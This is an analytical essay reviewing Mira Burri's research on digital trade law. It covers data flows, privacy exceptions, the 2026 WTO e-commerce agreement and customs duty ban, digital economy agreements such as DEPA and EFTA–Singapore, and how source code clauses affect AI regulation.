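EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that the agreements with Singapore and South Korea could leave the EU unable to defend human rights effectively. Burri, by contrast, thinks the EU has kept "ample regulatory leeway" for its data protection and other measures. Her case is strongest on privacy, where the EU has special clauses. EDRi is concerned with all of the EU's digital rules, including future ones, many of which would probably have to rely on the ordinary exceptions.

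### Has trade trumped data protection?

*Cross-Border Data Flows and Privacy in Global Trade Law*, Burri's 2023 article in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, examines how trade agreements frame data protection and reconcile it with trade. In another article that year, *Digital Trade Law and Human Rights*, she writes that the United States and the CPTPP countries chose to prioritise trade over privacy, while the EU protected its room to regulate. Like the EU, China attaches conditions to data flows, but its regime is stricter and more opaque, and has less to do with fundamental rights. By 2025 Burri had concluded that only the EU was providing proper safeguards.

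Much of the EU's protection of personal data lies outside its trade agreements. The European Commission decides unilaterally whether another country's data protection is adequate, and the EU's Court of Justice can overturn its decisions. The court struck down two arrangements for transfers to the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020, because they did not sufficiently protect EU citizens' data. A strong privacy clause in a trade agreement therefore keeps the agreement from interfering with laws that protect data, but it does not guarantee that data will be safe abroad.

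Countries can also belong to several models at once. Japan has an adequacy decision from the EU but is also a leading advocate of a rival, American-led system for cross-border transfers. Its domestic law reconciles the two by barring companies from using the American-led system to send EU citizens' data on to other countries. This seems workable, although companies have to keep track of where each person's data came from.

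In 2024, Burri and Kholofelo Kugler broadened the question in "Regulatory Autonomy in Digital Trade Agreements", an article that followed a study for the Swiss economics ministry. In her 2025 article, Burri cites it to show that the number of digital trade commitments with exceptions and other flexibilities has clearly risen, especially since the CPTPP. More exceptions do not necessarily mean more autonomy, and Burri considers their value uncertain because no tribunal has yet ruled on how they apply to such measures.

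Svetlana Yakovleva, a specialist in privacy and trade law, is more sceptical of trade law's role. Her 2020 article "Privacy Protection(ism)" is subtitled "the latest wave of trade constraints on regulatory autonomy". According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, its central problem is how to tell data protection from "data protectionism". Burri cites the article to support her claim that the EU's exceptions are subjective. But in 2023 Yakovleva, Irion and Margot Kaminski argued that data privacy should not be in trade law at all.

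Other scholars want international minimum standards for privacy, either in a separate treaty or through a procedural agreement linked to WTO dispute settlement. Burri thinks current geopolitics makes both such standards and the removal of privacy from trade law unlikely. This judgement about feasibility leaves open which would be better.

### Too much room for states, or too little?

Burri's edited book *Big Data and Global Trade Law* (2021) brought economists and political scientists into a debate that lawyers had dominated. The contributors asked which models of data governance are viable in trade law. Martina Ferracane wrote on the costs of data protectionism, and Manfred Elsig and Sebastian Klotz on how data provisions spread from one agreement to another. A separate part, *Safeguarding Privacy and Other Users' Rights in the Age of Big Data*, opens with Urs Gasser's chapter on how law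 and technology might together protect privacy. The book's main contribution was to present the economic case against restrictions on data flows alongside governments' reasons for them.

One of its chapters, by Andrew Mitchell and Neha Mishra, also discusses how WTO law could deal with differences between national rules. Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2023) take up the idea in *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination*, arguing that privacy laws can deter trade even when they treat domestic and foreign companies alike, because a company must follow a different law in each market. As an example of compliance costs, they cite official estimates that Britain's proposed Online Safety Bill would add content moderation costs equal to 7.5% of turnover for the companies with the highest reach and risk. If several countries passed similar but not identical laws, only large companies might be able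 to afford to comply.

Evenett and his co-authors consider the exceptions in digital trade agreements part of the problem because they give governments little reason to bring their rules closer together. They propose extending principles from the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers product standards, to digital services. Governments would have to base their rules on recognised international standards where possible, and could accept one another's rules as equivalent.

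This could give the fitness-app company one set of privacy requirements instead of several. The effect on a country with a strict privacy law would depend largely on the standard chosen. The OECD guidelines are an obvious candidate, but Burri describes them as a bare minimum. Harmonising on that basis could make strict laws harder to defend, so the proposal needs a stronger international standard to satisfy both sides.

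Governments may not be willing to go that far anyway. *The Effectiveness of Digital Trade Agreements* (2025), a study in the *Journal of World Trade*, examines agreements concluded by the United States, the EU and China. It finds that all three are generally reluctant to accept rules that would significantly change their own laws on data flows, data localisation and source code, because they value their autonomy in these areas. American support for free data flows fits this pattern, since such rules required little change to the country's weak privacy law. The United States pushed for them in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the CPTPP's predecessor, which it left in 2017, and again in the USMCA. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for such rules in the WTO talks to keep its own policy options open.

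If the study is right, the largest powers have given up less autonomy than the binding language suggests. The study does not show whether the same is true of smaller countries that join agreements on terms written by others, which was the situation that concerned the Waitangi Tribunal.

All of this work relies heavily on treaty texts. The texts are good evidence of what a state has promised, which aims it can invoke and whether it must show necessity, but readers cannot tell from them how strictly a tribunal would apply the CPTPP's test. In *Privacy Before Trade*, Rotenberg (2021) expects future WTO cases on privacy-based restrictions to depend on necessity and on the conditions against discrimination and disguised protection. A single ruling could therefore change the practical meaning of many similar clauses.

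Evidence of state practice would be just as useful. Governments may drop or weaken privacy bills because they fear a trade complaint, and the texts would not show this. Researchers would need to examine legislative records, correspondence between trade and justice ministries, and complaints that never reached a tribunal. Such evidence could also show whether RCEP members use their wide discretion to protect privacy, control information or favour local companies.

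### Free speech and development

Burri's articles on human rights extend the argument beyond privacy. She points out that a government can use data localisation to censor and monitor people, or to keep their data out of countries with weak protection. A rule that treats localisation only as a trade barrier does not distinguish between these uses.

Some trade lawyers once hoped that WTO law could reduce censorship by opening markets. A WTO dispute over China's restrictions on imported publications and films, decided in 2010, disappointed them. China could continue to censor on grounds of public morals if it used a method that restricted trade less. In effect, the solution was to "nationalise" the censorship, as Burri puts it, by having the state do the screening itself. Because a necessity test measures the harm to trade, censorship that burdens importers less can still restrict what people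 read and watch just as much.

The USMCA and the 2019 US–Japan digital trade agreement limit the liability of online platforms for what their users post, much as Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act does. Burri accepts that this protection is critical for free speech online, but she objects that the agreements carry American standards into countries with different traditions, at a time when many governments want platforms to do more about disinformation. She has similar concerns about source code clauses, because regulators may need access to software to check for discrimination.

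In 2025 Burri concluded that digital trade law creates "a false hierarchy of fundamental freedoms", in which privacy gets most of the attention and other rights become marginal. The imbalance is real, but it exists partly because data flow clauses affect privacy law more directly than most other human rights law. It is also unclear whether more trade rules on speech would help. Burri quotes Tomer Broude and Holger Hestermeyer's warning that defending free speech would be "too heavy a burden" for the WTO and other trade agreements. She calls on human rights lawyers to follow trade negotiations more closely and on trade officials to consider more rights, but does not work out which rights should have their own clauses.

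Of the agreements with digital trade provisions that Burri counted up to November 2024, only 27 included any of the least developed countries. Clauses on digital inclusion, which promise to help groups such as women and rural populations take part in digital trade, appeared in five treaties in 2022 and twelve by 2025. Almost all are soft, and in her view even the UK–New Zealand agreement, under which the parties "shall cooperate" on inclusion, creates no real obligation. None of the treaties provides for monitoring or for consequences if a party does nothing.

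The digital protocol to the African Continental Free Trade Area goes further than most trade agreements, with articles on digital skills and infrastructure. Burri wants binding commitments to help poorer countries build the capacity to regulate. She also wants technology transfer and rules on access to data that would help their companies develop AI. Richer countries would have to pay for some of this or share assets their companies now control, which may be why promises to cooperate have been much easier to agree on.

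## Treaty proposals and commissioned studies, including on AI

The WTO is the obvious place for rich and poor countries to agree on digital trade rules, and Burri has been writing about a WTO treaty for more than a decade. The University of Lucerne lists a 2016 chapter on "future-oriented" multilateral rules and a 2021 article called "Towards a New Treaty on Digital Trade". *A WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (Burri, 2023) examines the Joint Initiative on E-commerce, the negotiations among a group of WTO members.

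She compared WTO members' proposals with what states had already accepted in the CPTPP, the USMCA, RCEP, the EU's agreements and the first DEAs, to find where they converged and diverged. She wanted a treaty to settle questions that the WTO agreements leave open, give members a platform for cooperation, and provide "legal certainty and equity". She judged a deal's viability by whether it could adequately address an economy that runs on data. In 2023 she saw broad agreement among WTO members that it was time to finish a treaty. After the United States changed its position on data flows that October, the negotiators produced a text much narrower than the agreements she had used for comparison.

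### The WTO text and the customs duty ban

Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, published a stable text in July 2024. Much of it is meant to make electronic trade easier, with rules on signatures, contracts, invoices and paperless customs procedures. It also covers consumer protection, spam, personal data, cybersecurity and telecommunications. It has no rules on data flows, data localisation or source code, although rules on these subjects are among the most binding in recent trade agreements.

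Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer (2025), in *Digital Economy Agreements*, call the text "DEA-minus" in breadth and depth. They expect it to do little about the differences between national rules, so they expect governments to keep looking for other places to negotiate. Their assessment is hard to dispute on data. They credit the text with doing more than DEAs for developing countries, through transition periods and help with capacity building. A small exporter could also gain more from a common approach to electronic contracts in dozens of countries than from an advanced data clause between two.

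The agreement's legal status is still in dispute. In February 2025 its supporters asked the WTO to add it to Annex 4, which contains agreements that bind only the members that join them. Any member can block such an addition, and some did. So on 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members covering about 70% of global trade adopted interim arrangements for applying the agreement among themselves, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). The agreement will enter into force once 45 of them have deposited their acceptances, under the declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The group has since grown to 67. World Trade Scanner's *E-Commerce Agreement May Move to Plurilateral Frame Soon* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target.

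The United States stayed out, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017 (Ravi Kanth (2026), in *MC14*). In July 2026, the United States joined Brazil, India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's place in the WTO. In October, it argued at the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, that the Director-General had no authority to receive countries' acceptances while the agreement remained outside WTO law. The EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The Swiss government's consultation on the agreement runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*), so Swiss acceptance is unlikely before then.

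At the Yaoundé conference, WTO members also failed to renew their ban, first agreed in 1998, on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads and streamed films. The United States and most other members wanted to extend the ban to the end of 2030. Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), which gives the American side. The ban expired on 30 March. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls this the first lapse since 1998, but the law firm Hogan Lovells counts an earlier one from 1999 to 2001. The General Council took no decision on the ban in October (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

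The immediate effect is probably small. On 1 April, 23 members, including Switzerland and the United States, promised to keep transmissions duty-free (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The new e-commerce agreement also bans these duties, and every DEA that Burri and colleagues studied makes the ban permanent between its parties. Companies are more exposed to duties in countries that have made none of these promises, but those governments would still have to work out how to tax a download at the border.

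### How digital economy agreements work

Burri and colleagues counted ten digital economy agreements (DEAs) with published texts in November 2025, six of them in force. Singapore is a party to six of the ten. Most of the other parties are rich countries, but the African Continental Free Trade Area's digital protocol includes many poorer ones. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) finished the main negotiations on another agreement in October 2025. The United States signed an early DEA with Japan in 2019 but has shown no sign of following the model since. Its 2025 trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia contain only limited digital provisions.

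The parties negotiate a DEA separately from other trade matters, even when it ends up as part of a wider trade agreement. In ordinary trade talks, a government might have to make concessions on sugar quotas to get a clause on paperless trading. The team thinks avoiding such bargains helps explain why DEAs cover so many digital subjects and why governments conclude them quickly. It may also help explain why many of the clauses are soft, since negotiators cannot offer a reluctant government better access for its farm exports in return for a binding promise.

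DEPA, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded, has the most distinctive structure, with 16 modules on subjects such as data, digital identities and emerging technologies. A country can join the whole agreement or copy individual modules into its other treaties. South Korea completed its accession process in May 2024, and Peru had largely finished its negotiations by January 2026. China and Canada began the accession process in 2022.

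Most other DEAs replace the digital chapter of an existing trade agreement or add one. Singapore's agreements also come with memoranda of understanding on subjects such as AI and electronic invoicing, with nine for Australia, seven for the United Kingdom and three for South Korea. Memoranda are non-binding and need no ratification, so they are easier to conclude and update. The African protocol instead has eight binding annexes with detailed rules.

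The table compares two DEAs with the WTO text. A "yes" means only that the agreement has a clause on the subject, and that clause may be soft.

| Subject | DEPA | EFTA–Singapore | WTO text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on customs duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic invoicing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal data protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data flows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on data localisation | Yes | Yes | No |
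| Source code | No | Yes | No |
| AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digital identities | Yes | Yes | No |

DEAs are less uniform than the name suggests. Burri and colleagues exclude the e-commerce agreements of ASEAN and the South American bloc Mercosur because these lack the "expansive, and innovative" coverage of a DEA. Yet they include the US–Japan agreement, which they admit is close to an ordinary digital trade chapter, and the EU–South Korea agreement, which has no clauses on AI, digital identities or competition policy. The real common feature of their ten agreements is that they were negotiated separately. Claims that DEAs are innovative apply mainly to those involving Singapore, the two British ones and the African protocol, and much less to the EU's.

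They also illustrate DEPA's scope by comparing its 65 provisions and 10,887 words with the CPTPP, which by their count has 18 provisions and 2,706 words. The comparison is a little unfair, because the CPTPP figures must be for its e-commerce chapter alone. DEPA is a complete treaty, so it needs its own modules on dispute settlement, exceptions and final provisions, which the CPTPP puts in other chapters.

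### Are soft rules worth having?

The team argues for soft rules on subjects such as AI because governments do not yet know what they want to promise. A clause on cooperation gives officials a reason to meet and compare experience as the technology changes. They can agree on binding rules later if they find common ground. Waiting for a binding text could mean years without any contact on the subject under a treaty.

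The obvious objection to such clauses is that they bind no one. If two governments only agree to "endeavour" to cooperate on digital identities, neither has to recognise the other's system, and companies get nothing they can rely on. Most DEAs are subject to dispute settlement, but that helps little when a clause contains no clear duty. Soft clauses can also let ministers announce an agreement on AI without changing any policy.

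Burri and colleagues reply that soft rules can harden, and offer DEPA as proof. A 2023 protocol, in force since March 2024, made four of its clauses subject to dispute settlement:

- equal treatment of foreign digital products;
- products that use cryptography;
- data flows;
- data localisation.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because all three founding members of DEPA also belong to the CPTPP, whose e-commerce chapter already has clauses on three of these subjects. In the protocol, governments therefore tightened rules they already knew well. To support the argument about learning, the team would need a case in which a new, soft clause, such as the one on AI, led to a binding rule because cooperation had worked.

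The team says that the real impact of DEAs is unclear, as is whether they reduce the differences between countries' rules or add to them. It agrees with Deborah Elms, who wrote a study of the EU–Singapore agreement, that nobody yet knows how the memoranda will help digital trade. Sisto and van der Marel's estimate that soft provisions increase trade is too fragile to settle the matter. Records of what officials did after signing would be more useful. For instance, two governments that had agreed to cooperate on electronic invoicing could report how many companies now send invoices between their systems.

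Soft rules still seem reasonable for AI, where a binding rule could commit governments to a mistake. They are harder to justify for electronic invoices or signatures, because these are well understood and companies need certainty about them.

### The EFTA–Singapore agreement

The agreement that EFTA's four members signed with Singapore on 25 September 2025 brought Switzerland into this group of treaties. Burri, who advises EFTA, wrote a piece for the news site Swissinfo that November, under a headline that placed Switzerland "among vanguard" countries in shaping the digital age. In 2026, Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer wrote about the agreement in the Swiss law journal *Jusletter*, in an article subtitled "Positioning Switzerland in the Landscape of Digital Trade Law".

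The change is substantial for EFTA, whose 2002 free trade agreement with Singapore had almost no digital rules outside intellectual property. The new agreement adds a chapter on the digital economy and a separate article on where financial firms may keep their computing facilities. The chapter has clauses on AI, financial technology, digital identities and source code. EFTA's 2023 agreement with Moldova, one of its few advanced treaties on digital trade, has no clauses on AI or digital identities.

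EFTA also kept some freedom to regulate. The chapter excludes audiovisual and broadcasting services. Article 36-AD lets a party take measures it "deems necessary" to protect its essential security interests in critical public infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and communications networks, against deliberate attempts to disable or degrade them. This wording leaves much of the judgement to the state. Burri and colleagues treat the clause as new among DEAs. The right to regulate appears in the preamble, where it adds little protection.

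"Vanguard" fairly describes the agreement's range of subjects, but it slightly overstates Switzerland's contribution, since Singapore had already used most of these clauses with other partners.

### AI and access to source code

Seven of the ten DEAs have a separate clause on AI or on emerging technologies generally. These clauses typically provide for cooperation on ethical and governance frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use of AI, and they usually leave governments free to regulate AI as before. Source code clauses, which appear in every DEA except DEPA, may restrict AI regulation much more, even if they never mention AI.

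Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller wrote the policy briefs "Source Code Regulation in Trade Agreements" (February 2025) and "Emerging Technologies Regulation in Digital Trade Agreements" (April 2026). The University of Lucerne lists them as written for the World Economic Forum and "ACKF", probably the ASEAN–Korea Cooperation Fund.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP bars governments from demanding the source code of foreign mass-market software as a condition for importing, selling or using it, unless the software is for critical infrastructure. The ban would probably cover a recruitment program sold to thousands of employers. The article has no specific exception for regulators, so a government that wanted to check whether the program discriminates against women would have to argue that its inspection is not a condition of sale or use, or rely on the treaty's general exceptions.

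Article 19.16 of the USMCA has a wider ban, which covers algorithms expressed in source code as well as the code itself, but a clearer exception. A regulator or court can demand access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as it guards against unauthorised disclosure. If a rejected applicant complained about the recruitment program, the regulator could obtain the code. A law that made every developer submit its code before selling a program would be much harder to defend, because the demand would not be tied to a specific case.

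This matters for AI because a regulator may want to find discrimination before thousands of people have been turned down for jobs. The EU's agreements with Singapore and South Korea leave regulators more room to act, and Burri and colleagues point to the agreements' full exceptions on source code and data flows. The EU–Singapore agreement mentions AI only as a subject for cooperation, apart from the footnote that counts trustworthy AI among the legitimate policy aims.

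A good reason to protect source code is that companies worry officials will leak it to local competitors or use it to find security weaknesses, and some would rather leave a market than hand it over. But in December 2023 Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, called some digital trade provisions, including the bans on forced disclosure of source code, "policy suicide".

How much the bans hinder an AI regulator depends partly on the regulator's methods. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends heavily on the numerical values it has learned from data, so the source code alone may reveal little about why it rejected a job applicant. Without seeing the code, a regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. It might also ask for the training data or the learned values. It is unclear whether "source code" in older clauses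 includes those values, and future treaties could avoid much of the uncertainty by specifying whether it does. They could also let regulators inspect high-risk systems before launch, under strict confidentiality.

DEPA offers a simpler option, with an AI clause but no source code clause. Countries that want to cooperate on AI without limiting their access to software could use it as a model. Burri and colleagues say at one point that DEPA's 2023 protocol strengthened a rule on source code, but their footnote lists the cryptography clause instead.

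### AI in film and television

Burri's first writing on AI was about culture. She wrote the chapter "Cultural Diversity Policy in the Age of AI" for a 2020 report in the *IRIS Special* series, published by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body in Strasbourg. In 2024 she wrote a second chapter for the series, "Diversity and Pluralism in the Audiovisual Sector with the Rise of Artificial Intelligence".

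These chapters continue the work on "exposure diversity" and her 2019 paper on how easily people can discover local, regional and national content. In 2020 the main question about AI in this area was how recommendation systems choose what to show people. By 2024 generative AI could also write scripts and produce voices and images. A streaming service could offer far more material while most viewers still saw the same few titles.

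A government might order streaming services to recommend more national films. Whether trade law allows this depends on which agreements the country has signed. The CPTPP, DEPA and the Australia–Singapore agreement have clauses on equal treatment of foreign digital products, and a foreign studio could complain that the order disadvantages its films. The CPTPP's clause does not apply to broadcasting or subsidies, but on-demand streaming may not count as broadcasting. The EU's agreements with Singapore and South Korea exclude audiovisual services, as does EFTA's with Singapore, so the parties have more freedom to regulate film and television recommendations. In 2024, Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller wrote a paper on the equal-treatment rule, which again connected her trade work with her older interest in culture.

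### Studies for governments and international bodies

Much of Burri's recent policy work is for governments, development agencies and international bodies. The University of Lucerne lists these studies, among others:

| Date | Subject | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Digital trade in Malawi | Government of Malawi, commissioned by the German development agency GIZ |
| January 2024 | Regulatory autonomy in digital trade agreements | SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's office for trade |
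| 2025 | Data flow rules and their implications for ASEAN | World Economic Forum and ACKF |
| March 2026 | Developing countries and digital trade | Japan's mission in Geneva |
| March 2026 | British digital trade agreements and their implications for regulators | UK government |
| April 2026 | Data protection in digital trade agreements | World Economic Forum and ACKF |

She wrote all but the first two with Vásquez Callo-Müller. A commission shows that an official body wanted the analysis, but not that the analysis changed a treaty or a law.

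The British report is for the regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the authorities for competition, communications, data protection and financial services. These regulators do not negotiate trade agreements but have good reason to study them. The United Kingdom has joined the CPTPP and has DEAs with Singapore and Ukraine. Both DEAs contain clauses on data flows, source code, AI and competition policy. If the data protection authority wanted to restrict a transfer abroad, or the financial regulator wanted to see the software behind a lending decision, it would need to know whether a treaty limits its options and which exceptions apply. A regulator that found out only after drafting a rule might have to rewrite it or defend it in a trade dispute.

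Japan's interest is easier to connect with the WTO talks, which it led with Australia and Singapore. Japan's mission received the report on developing countries in the month of the Yaoundé conference, when the agreement's supporters were trying to add it to WTO law despite objections from India and others. The agreement still needs 45 acceptances. Its promised help with capacity building is one of the few things it offers poorer countries that most DEAs do not.
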